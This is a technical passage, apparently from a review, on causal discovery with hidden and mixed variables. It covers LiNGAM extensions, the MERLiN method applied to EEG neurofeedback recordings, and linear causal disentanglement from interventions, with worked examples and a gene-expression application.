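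Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*, extend this idea to disturbances that hidden common causes have made dependent. They write x = Bx + z, where B is the same in all domains, the distribution of z changes between domains, and the entries of z may depend on one another. Their procedure replaces ICA with any method that can use these changes to identify z up to permutation and scaling, then applies the LiNGAM steps to obtain B. Finally, it tests the recovered disturbances for dependence and marks a hidden common cause between any two that are dependent. One method for the first step assumes that the disturbances are independent and normal within each domain, with means and variances that differ between domains. It needs two domains between which each disturbance's variance changes by a different factor.

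If the first step succeeds, the procedure recovers every direct effect among the observed variables, but it can miss a common cause. For example, suppose U1 and U2 are independent normal variables with equal variance, and the disturbances of two observed variables are U1 + U2 and U1 − U2. The disturbances share both causes, but they are independent because they are jointly normal and their covariance is zero. To recover the complete graph, Xu and colleagues have to assume that no such cancellation occurs. They also need B to stay the same across domains, so the result would not hold if a condition changed the direct effects. Some of the methods they use come from research on hidden causal variables, which uses data from several environments in a similar way.

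### Measurement error

Measurement error can be indistinguishable from a hidden common cause. Suppose a variable z1 causes x2 through x2 = 0.8z1 + e2, but the instrument records x1 = z1 + m1, where m1 is measurement error. If z1 = e1, the columns of the mixing matrix are (1, 0.8) for e1, (1, 0) for m1 and (0, 1) for e2. A hidden cause that affected x1 with strength 1 and x2 with strength 0.8, with no causal link between x1 and x2, would produce the same three columns.

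The regression test fails as well. If e1 and m1 have equal variance, regressing x2 on x1 gives a coefficient of 0.4 and a residual of 0.4e1 − 0.4m1 + e2, which shares both e1 and m1 with x1. Neither direction of regression leaves a residual independent of the regressor, so DirectLiNGAM lacks the asymmetry it uses to find the cause. We also can't tell from the columns which variable is the cause if we don't know which instrument is noisy. The columns would be the same, up to scaling, if x1 were error-free and depended on a true variable that x2 measured with noise.

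Yang, Kiyavash and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error*, prove that reversing every arrow in a model with measurement error gives a model with hidden common causes. They also prove that the mixing matrices of the two models are transposes of each other, leaving out the columns for pure measurement error. Any result about what can be learned from the mixing matrix of one kind of model therefore carries over to the other.

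They use this to work out how much of the graph can be recovered despite measurement error, assuming that overcomplete ICA or a similar method can recover the mixing matrix. If no variable's total effect on its descendants cancels to zero, the matrix determines a causal order among groups of variables. Within each group, one variable directly causes all the others, but it may be impossible to tell from the data which one. A stronger assumption, which also rules out certain coincidences among the coefficients, makes the links between groups identifiable, but still not which variable in a group causes the others. For hidden common causes, the same assumption is enough to recover all the arrows. This agrees with the example of h above, where both candidate models had the same arrows and differed only in the arrows' strengths.

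### Exact relations between variables

LiNGAM also requires every variable to have its own disturbance. If x2 = 2x1 exactly, then x1 = 0.5x2, and Yang, Ghassami and colleagues note in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) that no observations can show which variable causes the other. Such data also break the usual procedure at its first step, whitening, which would divide by zero because the covariance matrix has a zero eigenvalue.

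With more variables, we can sometimes infer causal direction even when relations are exact. Let x1 = s1, x2 = s2 and x3 = x1 + x2, with s1 and s2 independent. Then x3 has no disturbance of its own, but it contains both sources, while x1 and x2 contain one each. If every variable inherits all the sources of its causes, x3 can't be a cause of x1, because x1 would then contain s2. A variable's possible causes are therefore those whose sources are a proper subset of its own.

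A possible cause may not be an actual one, because s1 and s2 could act on x3 directly and produce the same recordings as if they acted through x1 and x2. Assuming that a separation method has recovered the mixing matrix correctly and that no coefficients cancel, Yang and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for the matrix to rule out such alternatives. One condition concerns whether a possible cause directly receives a source that the other possible causes do not. If it does, the amount of that source in the effect can be used to work out how strongly the possible cause acts.

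## Recovering one effect from mixed signals when a stimulus is randomised

LiNGAM derives a causal graph from the output of ICA, but only if the instruments record the causal variables themselves. EEG electrodes record mixtures of signals instead, and cortical sources that affect one another violate ICA's assumption of independence. Weichwald and colleagues therefore accept ICA for removing eye movements and muscle activity, which are plausibly independent of the cortex, but propose MERLiN (Mixture Effect Recovery in Linear Networks) for the cortical sources. Given a randomised stimulus and one source that the analyst can already extract, MERLiN is used to find a second source that the first one affects, without unmixing the rest.

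Let S be the stimulus, for example an instruction chosen at random in each trial. The hidden causal variables are C1, …, Cd, and the sensors record the linear mixture F = AC. The analyst needs samples of S and F, and a vector v of sensor weights for which vᵀF = C1. The aim is to find a second vector w for which Y = wᵀF is a multiple of some variable that C1 affects. Causal analysis usually constructs variables first and then tests the relations between them. MERLiN combines these steps by choosing w so that Y has the statistical properties of an effect of C1.

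### Two conditions that imply a causal chain

Those properties are:

1. Y depends on C1.
2. Y is independent of S given C1.

Suppose that S affects C1, nothing affects S (which randomisation guarantees), the causal graph has no cycles, and the Markov property and faithfulness hold. Weichwald and colleagues prove that any causal variable Y with both properties is then an effect of C1, and that S affects Y only through C1 (S → C1 → Y).

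The proof is by elimination. By the Markov property, condition 1 implies that C1 affects Y, Y affects C1, or some variable X affects both. Suppose that C1 does not affect Y. Then C1 is influenced by S and also by Y or X. If these influences are separate, C1 is their common effect. Knowing a common effect makes its causes dependent, so S and Y are dependent given C1. Otherwise, S acts on C1 through Y or X, or X is S itself. In each of these cases, S affects Y along a path that avoids C1. Knowing C1 does not block that path, so S and Y are again dependent given C1. This dependence contradicts condition 2, so C1 must affect Y. For the same reason, no path from S to Y can avoid C1.

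Condition 2 rules out a variable Y that is related to C1 only through a hidden common cause, h. For example, let C1 = S + h and Y = h + N, where S, h and N are independent with variance one. S and Y have zero covariance, but their partial covariance given C1 is 0 − (1 × 1)/2 = −1/2, so Y fails the condition. The partial covariance is negative because if C1 is high although S is low, h is probably high, and so is Y.

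The two conditions are sufficient for a causal link but not necessary, because a hidden common cause can conceal a true effect. If C1 affects Y and a hidden variable h affects both, S and Y are dependent given C1, so MERLiN will miss Y.

Grosse-Wentrup, Janzing and colleagues (2015), in *Identification of causal relations in neuroimaging data with latent confounders*, had proved a similar theorem for variables the analyst has already constructed. They connect it to instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate effects when they can't intervene on the cause. An instrument must be related to the cause, be independent of any hidden variables that affect both the cause and the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the cause. A randomised stimulus that meets the conditions above is an instrument for the effect of C1 on Y.

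### Why the mixing matrix has to be orthogonal

The theorem applies to causal variables, but MERLiN searches over weighted sums of them, and some sums meet both conditions without being effects. Weichwald and colleagues give the example S → C1 → C2, with a third source C3 that is unconnected to the others. C2 meets both conditions, but so does C1 + C3. This sum depends on C1 and, given C1, it varies only with C3, which is independent of S. The same is true of any aC1 + cC3 with nonzero a and c.

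To exclude these sums, the method assumes that A is an orthogonal matrix and searches only among vectors w perpendicular to v. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, so v, which is the first row of A⁻¹, is also the first column of A. That column contains how strongly C1 reaches each sensor. The weight of C1 in wᵀF is the dot product of w with that column, so it is zero when w is perpendicular to v.

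Without orthogonality, the recovered signal can still contain some of C1. For example, if C1 and C3 are unconnected sources with variance one, and the sensors are F1 = C1 + 0.5·C3 and F2 = C3, then v = (1, −0.5), and the perpendicular direction (0.5, 1) gives 0.5·C1 + 1.25·C3. This signal meets both conditions and has a correlation of 0.37 with C1, even though C1 affects nothing.

Orthogonality is a strong assumption for EEG. It requires every source to reach the sensors with the same overall strength, and the patterns of any two sources to be at right angles. But neighbouring patches of cortex produce similar patterns on the scalp. Whitening the data first would not help, because it makes the mixing orthogonal only if the sources are uncorrelated, and a cause and its effect are usually correlated. After whitening, every signal extracted perpendicular to v would be uncorrelated with C1, which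 would remove the dependence MERLiN searches for.

Weichwald, Grosse-Wentrup and Gretton's published code also accepts samples of C1 in place of v. This could suit an experiment with a separate recording of C1. But without v, the code cannot restrict its search to directions perpendicular to v, so C1 should not also be present in the mixture.

### The objective and the algorithm

The basic form of MERLiN assumes linear effects and Gaussian disturbances. Two variables are then independent given the others exactly when their entry in the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix, is zero. For the chain S → C1 → Y, with coefficients of one and unit-variance disturbances, the covariance matrix has rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 3). Its inverse has rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). The entry for S and Y is zero, so they are independent given C1.

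With the variables in the order S, C1, wᵀF, and P for the precision matrix estimated from the data, MERLiN maximises

f(w) = |P₂₃| − |P₁₃|.

The first term measures how strongly the candidate depends on C1 given S, and the second how strongly it depends on S given C1. Condition 1 does not mention S, but nothing affects S, so conditioning on it can't create a dependence that was absent before. Any dependence on C1 given S therefore implies condition 1, and both terms can come from the same matrix. The algorithm is as follows:

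1. Compute C1 = vᵀF for every sample.
2. Project the readings onto the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to v.
3. Choose a starting vector w of length one in that space.
4. Compute the candidate signal, its precision matrix with S and C1, and f(w).
5. Move w over the unit sphere in the direction that increases f fastest. Return to step 4 until the steps or the gradient become negligible.
6. Convert w back to weights on the original sensors.

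The design of the simulations in the paper shows how f ranks different kinds of source. Leaving out constant terms, it is

C1 = S + b·h + N1
C2 = C1 + a·N2
C3 = S + N3
C4 = b·h + N4,

and any further sources are unrelated noise. The hidden variable h and all the N terms have variance one, as does S. C2 is the effect to be recovered. C3 responds directly to S, and C4 shares a hidden cause with C1. With a = b = 1 and unlimited data, the equations give these scores:

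| Candidate | Size of entry with C1 | Size of entry with S | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2, effect of C1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C3, direct effect of S | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C4, shares a hidden cause with C1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Unrelated source | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Sums that outscore the true effect

Searching perpendicular to v still allows sums such as C2 plus an unrelated source, which also meet both conditions. Weichwald and colleagues argue that the objective will suppress the unrelated part because it acts as noise that reduces the dependence on C1. A short calculation, not in their paper, shows that this is true only if the effect is not too noisy.

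Let U be an unrelated source with variance one, and consider the candidate cosφ·C2 + sinφ·U. Given C1, it is independent of S. Its regression coefficient on C1 is cosφ, and the variance left over is a²cos²φ + sin²φ. The size of the precision entry is the coefficient divided by that variance, so

f = cosφ / (a²cos²φ + sin²φ).

At φ = 0, where the candidate is C2 itself, the score is 1/a², as in the paper. Setting the derivative to zero shows that this is the maximum only if a² ≤ 2. For noisier effects, the score peaks where cos²φ = 1/(a² − 1). At a = 2, this gives φ = 54.7° and a score of 0.289, compared with 0.25 for C2. The score is higher there because mixing in a quieter source lowers the leftover variance faster than it lowers the coefficient. This error would remain even with infinite data.

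The problem arises because the size of a precision entry depends on the candidate's scale. *Recovery of non-linear cause-effect relationships from linearly mixed neuroimaging data* (Weichwald, Gretton and colleagues, 2016) describes linear MERLiN as using partial correlations instead. These don't depend on scale, and adding an unrelated source always reduces them. With a = 2 and b = 0, the partial correlation between the candidate and C1 given S is 0.45 when the candidate is C2 and 0.38 when it is at 54.7°. The suppression argument therefore holds for partial correlations at any noise level, but not for the precision-matrix objective in the original paper.

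Neither choice removes another kind of false solution. With b = 1, one example is C4 + 0.5·C3. This sum has covariance 0.5 with S and 1.5 with C1, and C1 has variance 3 and covariance 1 with S. The sum's partial covariance with S given C1 is therefore 0.5 − (1 × 1.5)/3 = 0. It meets both conditions, although C1 affects neither C3 nor C4. Given C1, C3 depends positively on S and C4 depends negatively on it, and the two effects cancel in the sum. Faithfulness rules out such cancellations among the causal variables, but an optimiser can create them by choosing the weights. When the weight vector is scaled to length one, the sum has a precision-matrix score of 0.32, which is also above the 0.25 of a true effect with a = 2.

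Weichwald and colleagues say that an analyst can safely conclude S → C1 → wᵀF if the recovered signal meets the statistical conditions. The example shows that these conditions are not enough when some sources respond directly to S while others share hidden causes with C1. The analyst also needs to know that the recovered signal is a single causal variable, or at least a sum of effects of C1.

### Simulations

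For each combination of settings, Weichwald and colleagues ran MERLiN on 100 new data sets, every one with its own random orthogonal mixing matrix. They measured the angle between the recovered weights and the true ones, ignoring sign. They also computed the probability that a random direction would be closer to the truth, because in many dimensions nearly all directions are almost at right angles to the true one. If an estimate is 60° from the truth, 31% of random directions would be closer in five dimensions, but only about one in ten million would be in 100 dimensions.

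Accuracy fell with a higher noise level a or more dimensions, and rose with more samples. With 300 samples, the method did well at low noise (a = 0.1) in 100 dimensions and at moderate noise (a = 1) in five, but not when noise and dimension were both high. Results in high dimensions looked better on the probability measure than on the angle, but the angle matters more for recovering a causal variable. At 60° in high dimensions, a random guess would almost never do better, yet C2 contributes only a quarter of the squared weights, so the recovered signal may consist mostly of other sources.

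A two-valued stimulus worked as well as a Gaussian one. Changing the strength b of the hidden common cause made no visible difference, as the researchers expected, since C4 alone fails condition 2. But because the hidden variable connects C1 to C4 and not to the effect C2, the simulations tested whether hidden common causes lead MERLiN to a wrong source, but not whether it can find an effect that shares a hidden cause with C1.

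### Application to brain recordings

The method's main test on real data used a neurofeedback experiment in which three healthy people learned to control gamma oscillations, brain rhythms at 55–85 Hz, in the right superior parietal cortex. As Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues describe, each person watched a white ball whose height on the screen followed the strength of these oscillations. A target at the top or bottom of the screen showed whether to raise or lower the ball. The analysis used only the last two of each person's five sessions, because people needed practice to control the signal reliably. Each session had 60 one-minute trials, half in each direction, in pseudo-random order.

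In MERLiN's terms, S is the instruction, coded as +1 or −1, and C1 is the strength of the parietal oscillations. The vector v comes from a beamformer, a set of electrode weights designed to pass activity from one location in the brain and suppress the rest. Earlier studies had found that magnetic stimulation of the network that includes this parietal region changes activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. This led to the hypothesis that gamma oscillations in the parietal region affect those in the medial prefrontal cortex.

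Weichwald and colleagues had to adapt the algorithm because the quantity of interest is the logarithm of a signal's power, averaged over each trial, rather than its voltage. The log-power of a sum of signals is not the sum of their log-powers, so the software must combine the electrodes before computing the power, for every w it tries. They also multiplied the first term of the objective by the imaginary part of coherency, a measure of delayed interaction. Coherency is a correlation between two signals at one frequency, expressed as a complex number. Instantaneous mixing alone can't make its imaginary part nonzero, so this factor gives some protection against recovering a leaked copy of C1. With only 60 samples per session, they reduced the 121 electrodes to 33.

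The weights in w don't show where a signal comes from, because some of them cancel other sources. The researchers instead computed how strongly each electrode varied with the recovered signal and mapped that pattern onto the cortex. The medial prefrontal cortex appeared in five of the six sessions and in the average. The statistical relations differed considerably between sessions. The table gives absolute correlations, where Y is the log-power of the recovered signal.

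| Session | S and C1 | C1 and Y | S and Y | S and Y, given C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, first | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Person 1, second | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Person 2, first | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Person 2, second | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Person 3, first (S3R1) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Person 3, second (S3R2) | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.67 |

Session S3R1 fits the causal chain very well. The instruction and the recovered signal have a correlation of 0.83, which falls to 0.02 given C1. In a linear chain, the correlation between the two ends is the product of the correlations between adjacent variables. Here that product is 0.93 × 0.90 = 0.84, close to the observed 0.83.

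Session S3R2 does not fit a linear chain in which the instruction affects the recovered signal only through C1. Controlling for C1 lowers the signal's correlation with the instruction only from 0.93 to 0.67, and multiplying the correlations along the chain gives 0.84 rather than 0.93. The recovered signal also followed the instruction more closely than C1 did, which can't happen in such a chain. Weichwald and colleagues suggest that MERLiN essentially recovered the parietal signal again, because a search perpendicular to v weakens C1 without removing it when the mixing is not orthogonal. If the beamformer's output is a noisy measure of parietal activity, a different combination of electrodes could measure the same activity more accurately and would still correlate with the instruction given C1.

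The small values in the last column don't rule out a modest direct effect. Even for variables chosen in advance, 60 trials leave a margin of roughly ±0.26 around a partial correlation near zero. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) warns that inferring independence from such a result treats a lack of evidence against independence as evidence for it, and that more data or a more powerful test may overturn the causal conclusion. The variables here were also not chosen in advance, since MERLiN selected w partly to make the dependence on S given C1 small.

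### Comparison with an exhaustive search

Weichwald and colleagues judged their maps against an earlier analysis of the same recordings by Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues. The earlier group estimated the activity at 15,028 points on the cortex and tested each point separately. Their procedure first checks that S is correlated with both C1 and the activity at the point. It then regresses that activity on C1 and tests whether the residual is independent of S and C1 together. If it is, the activity must be independent of S given C1, because only the residual can vary once C1 is fixed. The residual test uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which, unlike correlation, can detect any form of dependence.

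This search found that parietal gamma activity affected the medial prefrontal cortex and the right anterior middle frontal gyrus, the latter of which MERLiN did not find. In all, 4,674 points (31.1%) passed the test for an effect of parietal activity. When the researchers reversed the test to check whether each point affected the parietal region, only nine (0.06%) passed.

Leakage could also produce the large difference between the two directions. If the estimated activity at some point mixes C1 with unrelated activity, it resembles the false solution C1 + C3. It passes the test as an effect of C1 but fails in the reverse direction, because a noisy copy of C1 lacks some of C1's information about S. In simulations, Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues estimated a false discovery rate below 1.5% with 30 trials per instruction, but the simulated signals did not leak into one another. MERLiN's coherency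 term addresses leakage more directly. However, MERLiN's agreement with the search is not an independent replication, because both analyses used the same six sessions, the same beamformer for C1 and nearly the same causal criterion.

### Several effects, direct effects and significance

If C1 affects several sources, any weighted sum of those effects can meet both conditions, but MERLiN returns only one. Weichwald and colleagues suggest that this may be why the anterior middle frontal gyrus was missing and why the maps differed between two sessions with the same person. Small changes in the data could favour a different sum. They propose excluding physiologically implausible weights. The 2016 paper also suggests projecting out each recovered direction and running the algorithm again, but neither proposal guarantees that the first signal recovered is a single source.

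MERLiN also can't identify C2 as an effect of C1 if S influences C2 by a route that bypasses C1. In that case, S and C2 remain dependent given C1. They would also remain dependent if C1 had no effect on C2 and a hidden variable affected both C1 and C2, so a conditional independence test can't distinguish the two cases. The researchers consider this a mild restriction if C1 is an early stage of processing. Visual stimuli, for instance, may affect the secondary visual cortex only through the primary visual cortex. The restriction is harder to justify when the stimulus is an instruction to control one's own brain activity, since a person might respond by tensing muscles, concentrating harder or changing strategy, each of which could affect many regions at once.

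Standard significance tests assume that the variables were fixed before anyone looked at the data. MERLiN optimises w to make one dependence large and another small, so these tests give misleading results on its output. For future work, Weichwald and colleagues suggest repeating the whole optimisation on many permuted versions of the data to obtain a valid threshold, and resampling the data to measure the uncertainty in w.

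The danger is greater when there are more sensors than samples, because some combination of sensors may then reproduce the stimulus exactly by chance. The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for complex weights from the objective. This would be needed for functional magnetic resonance imaging, where recordings typically have far more locations than trials.

Weichwald and colleagues also see an advantage in combining signals when effects cancel. In the earlier example, X2 = X1 + N2 and X3 = X2 − X1 + N3, so X3 is independent of X1 and a test on X3 alone detects no effect of X1. But X2 − X3 = X1 − N3, which tracks X1 closely if N3 is small, so an optimiser would give X3 a substantial weight. They argue that MERLiN could in principle detect the direct link from X1 to X3 in this way. However, the weight would be the same if X1 had no link to X3 and N2 were a hidden cause of both X2 and X3.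 A nonzero weight therefore shows that a signal is useful for the combination, but C1 may not affect that signal.

### The nonlinear extension and later methods

Linear MERLiN can miss an effect that leaves no correlation. If Y = C1² + N and C1 is distributed symmetrically around zero, Y depends on C1 but is uncorrelated with it. The 2016 extension by Weichwald and colleagues maximises

HSIC(C1, Y) − HSIC((S, C1), R),

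where R is the residual after predicting Y from C1 with a flexible nonlinear regression. The first term rewards any form of dependence on C1. The second penalises dependence between the residual and the pair (S, C1), using the same argument as the exhaustive search. The algorithm optimises the regression's settings together with w. To limit overfitting, it splits the samples into three parts and predicts each part with a regression fitted to the other two.

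On the neurofeedback recordings, the nonlinear version again pointed to the medial prefrontal cortex, and its average map closely resembled the linear version's. The researchers conclude that linear methods are enough for effects within one frequency band of EEG. The evidence for this is modest, because six sessions of 60 trials might be too few to reveal a moderate nonlinear effect. The result also covers only one pair of brain regions and one frequency band.

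Mastakouri, Schölkopf and Janzing, in *Selecting causal brain features with a single conditional independence test per feature* (2019), develop the causal test for a different purpose, which is to find the causes of one target, such as how well a person performs a movement, while allowing for hidden common causes. If the data include a known cause of each candidate, that cause can replace the randomised stimulus, and one conditional independence test per candidate is enough. In EEG from 21 people, the causes they detected agreed with the accepted account of the brain's motor pathways. But the method selects from existing variables, so an analyst with mixed recordings has to separate the sources first.

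In *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025) also start from a randomised treatment, but they look for its unknown effects among features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a neural network.

Other work tries to make ICA's output more stable. Ordinary ICA often gives different unmixing matrices for different people, partly because EEG caps sit differently and brains differ in shape. Weichwald and Peters describe coroICA, a 2019 method that uses the grouping of the data by person to find one unmixing matrix that also works for new people. In an EEG example, it made classifiers more accurate on people whose data it had not used. In their 2020 review, Weichwald and Peters said they knew of no generally applicable method for learning causal variables from complex, high-dimensional data. They proposed using differences between people, sessions and experiments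 as a check. If a signal's relation to its supposed effect changes between settings, even though nothing has acted on the effect directly, the signal is probably the wrong variable or an important cause is missing.

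## Recovering hidden causal variables from interventions and changing environments

MERLiN looks for one variable caused by a source that the analyst can already extract. Recovering all the hidden causal variables and the arrows between them is harder, because ICA finds only the product of the mixing and the causal model.

Write z for the hidden causal variables, B for the direct effects between them, e for their disturbances and G for the mixing matrix. The readings are then

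x = G(I − B)⁻¹e = He.

ICA can at best recover H, which does not determine G and B. For the direct effects B′ of any other acyclic graph, we can define G′ = H(I − B′). Then G′(I − B′)⁻¹ = H, so the new model gives the readings the same distribution. For example, we can always set B′ = 0, which makes G′ equal to H. The hidden variables are then the disturbances that ICA returns, none of which affects another. Leyes Carreno and colleagues conclude that the hidden graph cannot be recovered from one environment.

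### Two models of the same readings

Suppose that two sensors record two hidden variables perfectly, and that the first variable affects the second:

x1 = z1, with z1 = e1
x2 = z2, with z2 = z1 + e2.

The disturbances e1 and e2 both have variance one, and the readings are x1 = e1 and x2 = e1 + e2. Another model produces the same readings from two independent sources, u1 and u2. Its first sensor picks up only u1 and its second picks up both, so the rows of its mixing matrix are (1, 0) and (1, 1). In the first model, x2 contains z1 because z1 affects z2, whereas in the other model u1 reaches the second sensor directly.

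A perfect intervention on z2 distinguishes the two models. It replaces the old equation for z2 with z2 = e2, so the first model predicts that x2 = e2 and that the covariance of the two readings falls from 1 to 0. In the rival model, the second sensor still picks up u1 after an intervention on u2, so the covariance stays at 1. This reasoning assumes that the mixing stays the same. If the experiment also moved the sensors, the drop could be consistent with the rival model too.

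Some other interventions do not distinguish the two models. Doubling e1 gives x1 = 2e1 and x2 = 2e1 + e2 in both. Changing only the variance of e2 is also consistent with both models, because u2 could have changed in the same way.

### Linear causal disentanglement

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* turns this idea into a general method. It assumes that

- the hidden variables follow linear equations with an acyclic graph and independent disturbances
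- there are at least as many sensors as hidden variables, and the mixing is linear, free of noise and the same in every environment
- one environment is observational, and each of the others changes the equation of a single hidden variable
- those changes are perfect interventions, and every hidden variable is the target of one.

The analyst does not need to know which variable each intervention changed or which environment is observational. The method uses only covariances, so the disturbances may be Gaussian.

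It works with the readings' precision matrix Θ (computed with a pseudoinverse if there are more sensors than hidden variables). Let the row vector rᵢ hold the weights that extract the i-th disturbance from the readings, scaled to variance one. Then

Θ = r₁ᵀr₁ + r₂ᵀr₂ + … + r_dᵀr_d,

with one term for each of the d hidden variables. An intervention on one variable changes only that variable's term. In the example, e1 = x1 and e2 = x2 − x1, so r₁ = (1, 0), r₂ = (−1, 1), and Θ has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The perfect intervention on z2 replaces r₂ by (0, 1), which makes Θ the identity matrix. The new matrix minus the old one has rows (−1, 1) and (1, 0). Its rank, the number of independent directions in it, is two.

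Doubling e1 instead changes r₁ to (0.5, 0). The difference then has a single nonzero entry, −0.75, and its rank is one. This contrast holds in general. A perfect intervention on a variable without causes only rescales rᵢ, so the difference has rank one. On any other variable it also changes the direction of rᵢ, and the rank is two. The algorithm builds the graph from this fact:

1. Compute Θ in every environment. Its rank is the number of hidden variables.
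2. Subtract the observational Θ from each of the others.
3. Find a difference of rank one. The target in that environment has no causes, and the difference gives the direction of the weights that extract it.
4. Project the directions found so far out of the remaining differences, and choose an environment in which only one direction is left. The causes of its target are all among the variables already placed. Leave out the earlier directions one at a time to see which of them the target needs, and so work out its ancestors, meaning its direct and indirect causes. Repeat until every target has a place.
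5. For each target, take the weights that extract its disturbance under the intervention. A variable cut off from its causes equals its own disturbance, so these weights extract the variable itself. Together they form the unmixing matrix.
6. Apply the unmixing matrix to the observational Θ and factorise the result into a triangular matrix and its transpose. The triangular matrix gives B.

In the example, step 5 gives the weights (0, 1), so z2 = x2. In the observational data, r₂ = (−1, 1) means e2 = z2 − z1, so the effect of z1 on z2 is 1.

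One perfect intervention per hidden variable is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary. If a variable with causes never receives an intervention, another model can fit equally well with that variable replaced by its disturbance, as happened above when only e1 changed. When the causal variables are observed directly, d − 1 interventions are always enough, so observing only a mixture of them requires one more in the worst case. With a lucky choice of target, fewer interventions can reveal part of the answer. For example, an intervention on z2 alone produces a difference of rank two, which proves that z2 has a cause, but preliminary computations suggest that the covariances would still not determine the strength of the effect or the mixing.

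In practice, estimated matrices never have rank exactly one, so the finite-sample version treats a matrix as rank one if its largest singular value accounts for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. The researchers tested it on 500 random models with five hidden variables and ten sensors at each sample size from 2,500 to 250,000. As the sample size grew, errors in the mixing and the causal effects fell, and the share of models with every target correct rose.

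### An application to gene expression

The same paper applies the method to gene activity readings from 90,000 cells of a lung cancer cell line. Each cell overexpressed a version of KRAS, a gene whose mutations can cause cancer. Each of the 83 mutations served as one environment, and cells with the normal gene served as the observational environment.

The first test used ten high-impact mutations and 100 genes. The researchers fitted a model, generated artificial data from it, and found that the algorithm could recover the model from those data. But they used sample sizes of one million to 100 million, because the effects were weaker than in the earlier simulations. The real data set is at least ten times smaller than these samples.

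They then ran the algorithm on all 83 mutations and the 83 most variable genes. Five mutations at positions 12 and 13 of the KRAS protein, where cancer-driving mutations are known to occur, targeted highly connected hidden variables with several descendants. The researchers also computed the hidden variables for 589 lung cancer patients. Five of the variables were associated with survival at a significance level of 0.1 after correction for multiple tests.

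These results are plausible, but they don't test whether the causal arrows are correct. The finite-sample algorithm sets the number of hidden variables equal to the number of interventions and gives each intervention its own target. It therefore had to assign three different mutations at position 12 to three different hidden variables, regardless of what the mutations do in the cell. The method also assumes that each mutation completely disconnects its target variable from that variable's causes. The researchers call the output exploratory.

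The single-target assumption is partly testable, because it implies that no difference between precision matrices has a rank above two. In simulations with 2,500 samples, a check based on singular values distinguished models with one target per intervention from models with two at a rate well above chance. The check can miss violations, because interventions on two variables at once also produce differences of rank two if no hidden variable affects another.

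### More hidden variables than sensors

Covariances are no longer enough when the hidden variables outnumber the sensors. Leyes Carreno and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention per hidden variable is still sufficient if every disturbance is non-Gaussian. They use higher-order cumulants, which are statistics beyond the mean and variance that include measures of asymmetry and kurtosis. The cumulants of the readings form a table of numbers that splits into one simple term per disturbance. At a high enough order, this split is unique and gives the columns of H in each environment.

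The method then compares columns between environments. In the two-sensor example, the columns are (1, 1) for e1 and (0, 1) for e2. After the perfect intervention on z2, they are (1, 0) and some multiple of (0, 1). The target's column changes only in scale, because z2 still reaches the sensors in the same way. The column for e1 changes direction, because some of its influence used to pass through z2. Columns of other variables that are not ancestors of the target stay the same up to sign. These three patterns identify the target and its ancestors. The size of the change gives the total effect. The weight of e1 on the second sensor falls from 1 to 0, and dividing this drop by z2's weight on that sensor, which is 1, gives a total effect of 1.

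This recovers the graph, the effects and the mixing matrix. As with overcomplete ICA, it cannot recover the hidden variables' values in each sample.

The general algorithm also requires a lot of computation. To match columns, it tries every order and every combination of signs, which for seven hidden variables means 645,120 possibilities per environment. In tests with five sensors and 500 random models for each number of hidden variables, it recovered the correct graph every time with up to five hidden variables. With six and seven, the median error scores were 3.6 and 4.1, counting a missing or extra arrow as one error and a reversed arrow as two. These graphs had about 11 and 16 arrows on average. The errors disappeared when the researchers supplied the correct columns of H instead of the cumulants, so they came from splitting the cumulants, not from the causal step.

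### What soft interventions leave ambiguous

Drugs and genetic techniques often weaken a causal effect without removing it. Suppose that an intervention in the example halves the effect, so that z2 = 0.5·z1 + e2. The model with independent sources no longer fits, because the weight of z1 in the second reading has changed while the mixing has not. But many other models do fit. For nearly any number c, let

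z2* = z2 − c·z1,

and suppose that the second sensor records z2* + c·z1. The effect of z1 on z2* is 1 − c before the intervention and 0.5 − c after it. The data determine the change, −0.5, but neither of the two strengths. A perfect intervention settles the matter because the effect after it must be zero, which forces c = 0.

Further soft interventions on z2 don't help, because each new strength contains the same unknown c. Leyes Carreno and colleagues prove that no number of soft interventions can identify all the parameters of a linear model.

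From covariances and one soft intervention per variable, *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* also recovers the graph only partially, finding which variables are ancestors of which. These ancestor relations cannot distinguish the chain z1 → z2 → z3 from the same chain with an extra arrow from z1 to z3. The intervention must also change the strengths of the effects relative to the disturbance. If it changes only the disturbance's variance, even the ancestors may be impossible to recover.

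Higher-order statistics narrow the possibilities a little. With two hidden variables and one arrow, covariances leave six separate families of solutions, while higher-order cumulants leave a single family like the one indexed by c. With three variables, higher-order cumulants give no further information about the graph. With four variables, each an ancestor of all the later ones, eight graphs are possible. If z1 has a direct effect on z3 or z4, the data rule out the two graphs in which z1 acts only through z2. Otherwise, all eight remain possible.

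### Interventions with several unknown targets

Few real interventions affect only one variable. A drug may act on several pathways, and an analyst who has not yet found the hidden variables can hardly check which ones it changed. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) proves that perfect interventions still recover the graph and the variables, up to permutation and scaling, when each intervention has an unknown set of targets. The result allows nonlinear causal equations but requires additive noise and linear mixing.

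The method needs d sets of targets that are linearly independent when each set is written as a column of zeros and ones, with a one for every target. For three variables, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} qualify, but {1, 2}, {3} and {1, 2, 3} do not, because variables 1 and 2 always change together.

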